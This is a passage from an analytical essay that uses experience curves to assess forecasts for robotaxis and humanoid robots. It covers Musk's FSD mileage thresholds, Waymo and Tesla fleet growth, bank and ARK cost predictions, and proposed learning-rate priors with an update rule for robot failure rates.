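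*Robotaxi market forecast to grow, ARK estimates $0.25 per mile cost* reports ARK's estimate of about 50 million robotaxis worldwide by 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) counts roughly 7,000 in 2025 and predicts 6 million in 2035. From that 2025 count, the fleet would have to grow about sixfold every year to reach ARK's figure and nearly double every year to reach Goldman's. Even the lower of ARK's two revenue figures for Tesla in 2029 is larger than the $400 billion Goldman predicts for the entire world market in 2035. In a discussion published by Interactive Brokers, an ARK analyst called the fleet forecast "a bit of a leap of faith" because few carmakers outside Tesla had promised such volumes.

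Daniel (2023) recounts that Cathie Wood, ARK's chief executive, predicted in 2018 that Tesla's shares would reach $4,000 within five years. Adjusted for stock splits, they reached that price in 2021. This famous success provides little support for the method. Tesla had no robotaxis then, so the price reflected its car business and investors' hopes, and it later fell by half.

### Musk's mileage thresholds

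Elon Musk's 2016 forecast for self-driving is an unusually direct test of the idea that capability follows cumulative miles. He wrote in Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux* that worldwide regulatory approval would take about 6 billion miles. Tesla's cars were then gathering data over 3 million miles a day, and at that pace they would have needed five and a half years to reach 6 billion. They had driven 222 million miles on Autopilot by that October, according to Teslarati's *Tesla vehicles are getting smarter* (2016).

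Musk's dates were more ambitious than his mileage figure. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*, recalls his pledge of a million robotaxis in 2020. Hetzner also reports that Musk celebrated a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles between critical interventions in figures collected by volunteers, although their figure for city driving had risen only from 21 to 40.

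Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reports that Musk repeated the old 6-billion-mile threshold years later, this time counting miles driven with Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla's customers passed it in late 2025, but worldwide approval did not follow. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) reports that in January 2026, when customers had driven about 7 billion miles, Musk said safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion. Customers reached 10 billion in early May.

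Nothing changed for owners, who still had to pay full attention to the road (Carscoops, *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*). Musk's target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars was the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest (Electrek, *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, 2026). By October, Tesla had moved the target to the second quarter of 2027 and narrowed the promise. Owners would first be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026). As of December 2026, owners still have to supervise their cars.

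Riders have gained much more. Tesla enlarged its small unsupervised service in Austin around the start of June, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). The fleet's unsupervised total was 380,000 miles in late July and had passed one million by September 3, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). By late October it was nearly 2 million. Tesla was serving parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area all had safety drivers.

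Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles at the start of December. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It carries riders in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on December 10. The 10 million miles in the title may include supervised driving. Registrations also don't reliably show how many cars are in service. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the registered cars.

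A power law gives no reason to expect a breakthrough at any particular total. Going from 7 billion to 10 billion miles is about half a doubling, which at a 20% learning rate cuts failures by 11%. A reduction that small would matter only if the software had already been almost good enough in January. Tesla's driverless mileage did rise sharply within months of the 10 billionth mile, which could be cited in support of the threshold, but Tesla had begun driving without supervision before reaching it and afterward offered the service only in selected areas.

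Waymo's history is stronger evidence against a universal mileage threshold. It opened its driverless service after a little over 20 million road miles, about one five-hundredth of Musk's figure. Waymo also used laser sensors, detailed maps and billions of simulated miles, and its cars had to handle only a small area. The number of road miles a company needs depends on all of these factors.

### How fast driverless services have grown

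Waymo's growth in rides is the best commercial success in robotics so far, but it has not been steadily exponential. Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. A forecaster who extended that growth rate to November 2026 would have predicted more than 2 million a week. The actual number was a little over half a million, and Waymo's target for the end of the year was one million.

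Waymo's driverless mileage also leveled off, with 49.9 million miles in the first quarter of 2026 and 50.7 million in the second. Growth in rides shows that Waymo can put more cars on the road and that people want to use them, but it doesn't measure learning, since the fleet can double while the software stays the same.

Tesla's recent growth is faster but starts from a much smaller base. In October, Musk said the competition with Waymo "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo's figure was a weekly average from the spring. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week. Early growth rates like Tesla's are useless for long forecasts. Its Austin mileage had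 risen by 30% in a week, and at that rate it would exceed all driving in the United States in less than a year.

### Humanoid robots

Musk also made the most specific forecast of humanoid production. On a January 2025 call, reproduced in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025), he said Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He doubted it would reach that number, but expected several thousand and was confident they would be doing useful things by December. Omdia, a research firm, estimates Tesla shipped about 150. In January 2026, Musk said Optimus was still in development and Tesla's factories weren't using it in any material way.

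Musk also hoped to multiply production by five or ten every year until Tesla was making 100 million robots annually. At fivefold growth, starting from 150 robots instead of 5,000 would delay that target by only about two years. The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and Tesla had no production record to estimate it from.

Bank of America came closer for the industry as a whole. In April 2025 it predicted that makers would ship 18,000 humanoids that year. The research firm Omdia estimates that they shipped about 13,000, more than 5,000 of them from AgiBot, while IDC, another research firm, estimates about 18,000. A full count for 2026 isn't possible yet. The forecast was good, but it covered less than a year, and many of the buyers were laboratories, schools, entertainment companies and centers that collect training data. Their purchases are weak evidence of whether a humanoid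 can replace paid labor.

The banks have been cautious about hardware costs. Bank of America expected the parts for a humanoid to cost about $35,000 at the end of 2025 and $17,000 in 2030, when it expected makers to ship a million a year. If shipments grow steadily to that level, cumulative output doubles between six and seven times, so the implied learning rate is only about 10%. At a learning rate of 20%, the parts would cost about $8,000 in 2030. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, and that the price in rich countries would fall from about $200,000 to $50,000. That implies a learning rate of at most about 8%.

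Early evidence suggests these forecasts may be too pessimistic about cost. Goldman Sachs had expected the cost of making a humanoid to fall by 15 to 20% a year, but then estimated the 40% drop in 2024. However, a shift to cheaper kinds of robot could explain part of that drop.

In ARK's main humanoid forecast, Keeney and colleagues estimate a revenue opportunity of about $24 trillion a year "at scale". The forecast can't be scored because it has no date. They expected Optimus to contribute little to Tesla's value by 2029, a more careful judgment than Musk's.

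Independent roboticists have made mistakes in the other direction. The creator of the household challenges, for example, underestimated what robots could do without a sense of touch. Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the robot maker iRobot, predicted in January 2026 that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. His prediction has a date, but it will be hard to score unless people first agree on how to test dexterity.

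### What the cost curves left out

Most of the failed forecasts do not show that hardware costs stopped following an experience curve. Keeney calculated in 2017 that Waymo could charge about 70 cents a mile and make a profit, even with $150,000 of self-driving equipment on each car. In *Robotaxis Are Here*, Pueyo puts the price of a Waymo ride at around $2 a mile, about the same as Uber and Lyft. Keeney's figure already included expensive sensors, so they can't explain why the actual price is nearly three times as high. Waymo may be charging what riders will pay while its cars are scarce, but it also has costs that an experience curve for hardware doesn't cover.

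BCG (2026) estimates that an operator typically spends $15 million to $30 million before it can start commercial service in a new American city, mostly on software, connectivity and mapping. Spread over five years and 300 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, $20 million comes to about 27 cents a mile. That alone exceeds the 25 cents a mile that ARK forecasts for the total cost of a robotaxi ride. BCG expects the cost of entering a city to fall by about half.

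The cost of supervision depends on reliability. ARK Invest (2025) assumed that one remote operator would supervise ten cars soon after launch and 100 at scale. If an operator costs $30 an hour and each car averages 15 miles an hour, supervision costs 20 cents a mile with ten cars per operator and 2 cents with 100. The forecast of cheap rides therefore depends on much better software, and Wright's law for batteries or cars does not predict whether software will improve that much.

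At least one forecast also missed on hardware prices, which Wright's law is supposed to predict. In 2022 ARK Invest used the falling cost of batteries to predict that an electric car with a 350-mile range would match the sticker price of a comparable gasoline car in 2023. Battery prices rose in 2022, and American buyers generally still paid more for such a car in 2023. The learning rate may have been right over a decade, but it was not enough to predict the year the two prices would match.

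Forecasts of deployment missed by the largest factors because they depended on the technology becoming reliable on time. A solar module that costs more than its maker hoped still produces electricity, and people whose alternatives are expensive will buy it. A robotaxi that needs a person in the driver's seat saves no labor, so its market stays small until it is reliable enough to drive without one. If a forecaster expects a fleet to double every year, but the software becomes good enough four years late, the fleet will be one-sixteenth of the predicted size on any given date. Its makers will also have four fewer doublings of production behind them, so at a 20% learning rate each robot will cost about 2.4 times as much as forecast, even though the cost curve was exactly right.

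## What learning rate to expect for robots

Robots have too short a record to provide a reliable learning rate, so a forecaster has to start with an estimate based on the records of similar things. This starting estimate, called a prior, matters less as robot data accumulate. The three priors below are judgments based on the evidence. No published source gives them, and someone else could reasonably choose different values.

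| What falls | Central learning rate | 90% range | Experience needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making a given kind of robot | 18% | 5–30% | 3,100 times |
| Failure rate on a fixed task | 25% | 6–40% | 260 times |
| Failure rate on unfamiliar tasks and places | 12% | 0–30% | 260,000 times |

These rates include the effect of the research that usually accompanies growing experience, so extra production or operating hours alone would achieve less. The ranges matter as much as the central values. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) also treats the learning rate as uncertain, along with material prices and technical maturity, to get a range of costs.

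### Hardware cost

The closest precedents for robot hardware are manufactured products whose output grew quickly. Among the 51 products in the pooled data, those whose experience grew by more than 20% a year had a median learning rate of 23%. The sample leaves out products that never got cheaper. Adding them back lowered the median for the full list by about a fifth, and the same reduction would lower the 23% to about 18%.

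*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates fell between 5 and 40%. The top of the range should be lower for robots, because the technologies with the highest rates were mostly electronics and a robot consists largely of motors, gears and machined metal. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, Nordhaus considers Wright's law exponents of 0 to 0.5 realistic, which means learning rates of up to 29%. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013) gives expected rates of only 5 to 15% for the components of a proposed particle accelerator.

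Unitree's sales provide some early evidence from robots. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, all but 415 of them in 2025. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) puts Unitree's 2025 humanoid revenue at 868 million yuan, or about 166,000 yuan per robot. The average price in 2024 was 261,000 yuan, so the price fell by about 11% with each doubling of cumulative sales.

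The average cost of making one fell more slowly, from about 82,000 yuan in 2024 to 62,000 in the first nine months of 2025, or 8% per doubling. Part of that fall came from selling more of the smaller G1. Unitree's four-legged robots have a longer record. Their average production cost fell by 44% between 2023 and the first nine months of 2025, which implies a learning rate of at least 21%, although the mix of models changed here too. The first rate is below 18% and the second is above it, so the central estimate stays at 18%.

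*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a learning curve is valid only once a technology is on the market, and that costs may rise before then.

How soon costs fall depends on how quickly cumulative output doubles. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. If output grew steadily to 2 million a year, cumulative output would double about seven times. At an 18% learning rate, a given humanoid would then cost 25% as much to make as it does now, with a range of 8 to 70%.

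Industrial arms will get cheaper much more slowly. Makers have sold about 7 million since the 1960s and produce about 570,000 a year. Annual output doubles every eight years, so the total sold would take more than eight years to double.

### Published assumptions about robot costs

ARK Invest's learning rate is the highest. In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, Korus (2017) put it at roughly 50% for industrial robots and forecast that 3.4 million would sell in 2025 at less than $11,000 each. Actual output was about a sixth of that. The shortfall counts against ARK's view that falling prices would cause a surge in demand, but it doesn't disprove the learning rate.

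Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers how quickly robots could multiply once they can build more robots. It finds no trustworthy experience curve for robots and notes that ARK doesn't provide its raw data. From related industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to make. This corresponds to a learning rate of 13 to 50%.

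Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes 20% for humanoids, as a reasonable middle value between 5 and 40%. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost from $100,000 to $10,000. The starting price may matter more than the learning rate. Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $23,000 in 2025, and a $100,000 robot would need six or seven doublings to get that cheap at 20%. (The comparison is not quite fair, because Todd is interested in robots that can replace workers, and Unitree's mostly can't.)

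*Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) assumes a learning rate of 25% for industry in space, compared with a common value of 20% on Earth. It argues that a new industry has more to learn, and that robots will need fewer remote operators as they become more autonomous. The second reason is about reliability, so the 25% is not just a hardware learning rate.

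Other forecasts predict cost declines over time instead of learning rates. *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025) describes a forecast that the cost of making a humanoid will fall by 60 to 70% in ten years. If cumulative output grew a thousandfold in that time, the learning rate would be 9 to 11%, close to the 10% that Bank of America's forecast implies.

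### Reliability on a fixed task

Four kinds of evidence bear on how quickly a robot's failure rate should fall when its task and surroundings stay the same. The table averages their exponents rather than their learning rates.

| Evidence | Learning rate | Exponent b | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in development tests, middle of NIST's range | 27% | 0.45 | 40% |
| Robot training data, familiar tasks | 24% | 0.39 | 30% |
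| Waymo's injury crashes, adjusted for its mix of cities | 11% | 0.17 | 20% |
| AgiBot robots packing phones | 45% | 0.86 | 10% |
| Weighted average | 25% | 0.42 | |

The development tests get the most weight because they cover many machines under fairly stable conditions, although engineers did the learning. Waymo's record comes from commercial service, but its operating domain kept changing. The phone-packing result measures fleet learning most directly, but it is based on one task and very few failures. Doubling Waymo's weight would lower the average to 22%, and leaving Waymo out would raise it to 28%.

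The range of 6 to 40% is wider than these choices alone would justify because it allows for the early plateaus that NASA found in many tests and for updates that introduce new faults. A few robots may do better than 40%, particularly on narrow tasks with a limited number of ways to fail.

### Breadth of tasks

The central estimate for breadth is a learning rate of 12%, assuming that developers test each new version on the same unfamiliar tasks and places, which they keep out of the training data. Published experiments on unfamiliar tasks had an average learning rate of 10%, and the results from human video, at about 18%, justify a slightly higher estimate. Doubling the number of places in the training data cut errors by 27 to 44%, but a working fleet often doubles its hours without doubling the variety of its work. The rate could be close to zero for a fleet that repeats the same jobs, and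 30% for one that keeps moving into new places as it grows.

ARK Invest's *Robotics* is far more optimistic. It estimates that a humanoid is about 200,000 times as complex as a robotaxi, but expects humanoids to be as ready for commercial use by 2028 as robotaxis are today, based on Wright's law and the growth of Tesla's training computation. Even if each doubling of experience halved the remaining gap, closing it would take almost 18 doublings, or one every month or two to meet the 2028 date. ARK's ratio measures complexity rather than failure rate, and nobody has shown that it falls along an experience curve. A humanoid may not need to close the whole gap, however, since a stumble in a kitchen is less dangerous than a mistake at highway speed.

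### What the rates imply

Each cell below gives the number of doublings needed, followed by the total growth in experience.

| Learning rate | Failures 10 times rarer | 100 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3 (1,300 times) | 20.6 (1.6 million times) | 31 (2 billion times) |
| 25% | 8 (260 times) | 16 (66,000 times) | 24 (17 million times) |
| 30% | 6.5 (88 times) | 12.9 (7,700 times) | 19.4 (680,000 times) |
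| 40% | 4.5 (23 times) | 9 (520 times) | 13.5 (12,000 times) |
| 50% | 3.3 (10 times) | 6.6 (100 times) | 10 (1,000 times) |

Suppose a robot fails once in 100 attempts after its fleet has worked 100,000 hours, and customers will accept one failure in 10,000. The next table shows how long it would take to reach that rate with a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year, and with a fleet that starts at that size and doubles every year.

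| Learning rate | Robot-hours needed | Constant fleet | Fleet that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 163 billion | 3,300 years | 12 years |
| 25% | 6.6 billion | 130 years | 7 years |
| 30% | 770 million | 15 years | 4 years |
| 40% | 52 million | 1 year | 1 year |
| 50% | 10 million | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

A growing fleet makes the forecast much less sensitive to the learning rate, but someone has to buy robots that haven't yet reached the target. At a 25% learning rate, the fleet would grow to more than a million robots while they still failed too often for the customers in this example. The operator would have to sell them for easier work first, or pay people to supervise them.

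The figure of 100,000 hours is also easy to get wrong. If the robot's policy had already trained on 500,000 hours of human recordings, and each hour were as useful as an hour of the robot's own work, its starting experience would be six times as large. It would need six times as many additional hours for the same improvement.

### How to update the estimate

An operator can combine the prior for reliability with its own data by averaging exponents. If it has observed n doublings, a simple rule is

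updated b = (4 × 0.415 + n × observed b) / (4 + n)

Here 0.415 is the exponent for a 25% learning rate, and the 4 means that the prior counts as much as four observed doublings. This weight assumes that the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the exponent, which corresponds to the range of 6 to 40%, and that random shocks move the failure rate by about 30% either way during a doubling. An exponent estimated from one doubling then has a standard error of about 0.4. Averaging four doublings halves that to 0.2, which matches the prior's standard deviation.

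Suppose failures fall from 1% to 0.22% over three doublings. The observed learning rate is 40%, so the observed b is 0.737, and the updated b is

(4 × 0.415 + 3 × 0.737) / 7 = 0.553

The estimated learning rate is 32%, with a 90% range of 19 to 43%. To get from 0.22% to 0.01%, the operator should expect to need about 260 times its current experience. The estimate would be 65 times if it relied only on data from the operator's own three doublings of experience, and about 1,600 times if it ignored that data.

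| Doublings observed | Updated rate if failures fell 40% per doubling | Updated rate if failures fell 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 32% | 19% |
| 10 | 36% | 15% |

The data should count for less if the operator saw few failures. With ten failures in each test, chance alone would cause larger errors than the rule assumes. All the tests also need to use the same tasks and measure the current failure rate instead of the average since launch.

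### Why the past may mislead

Better learning algorithms could lower the whole curve or make it steeper. At a 25% learning rate, an algorithm that halves failures at every level of experience improves reliability as much as about 2.4 doublings of experience, but the fleet gets that benefit only once. An algorithm that raises the learning rate from 25% to 30% might make little difference at first, but it would cut the experience needed for a hundredfold improvement from 66,000 times the starting amount to 7,700 times.

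AI that does research could produce a steady series of such one-time gains. If it cut failures by an extra 30% a year, the growing fleet in the example would reach its target in a little over three years instead of seven. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay, suggests that the learning rate itself should depend on the learner's intelligence. This is plausible, because a better learner may draw a more general lesson from each failure. But if most remaining failures come from situations the fleet has never encountered, greater intelligence may do more to reduce failures at any given level of experience than to raise the learning rate.

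Expanding the range of conditions in which robots work can hide their progress, as it may have done for Waymo. An operator that updated its estimate using the overall failure rate would then become too pessimistic about the robots' original jobs.

Rare events can have the opposite effect and make early progress look too promising. Suppose 0.9% of attempts fail for ordinary reasons, which become 25% rarer with each doubling, and another 0.1% fail because of rare events that the fleet learns nothing from. The overall learning rate would be 21% over the first four doublings, 16% over the next four and 9% over the four after that. The robot would never reach one failure in 10,000 attempts, because rare events alone would cause one in 1,000.

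On tasks where robots still fail fairly often, they seem more likely to beat these estimates than to fall short of them over the next few years. Generalist's recent results suggest that better methods can matter more than many doublings of experience. At failure rates of one in 10,000 or lower, a plateau is more likely, because the remaining failures are rarer and developers have much less evidence that new methods prevent them.
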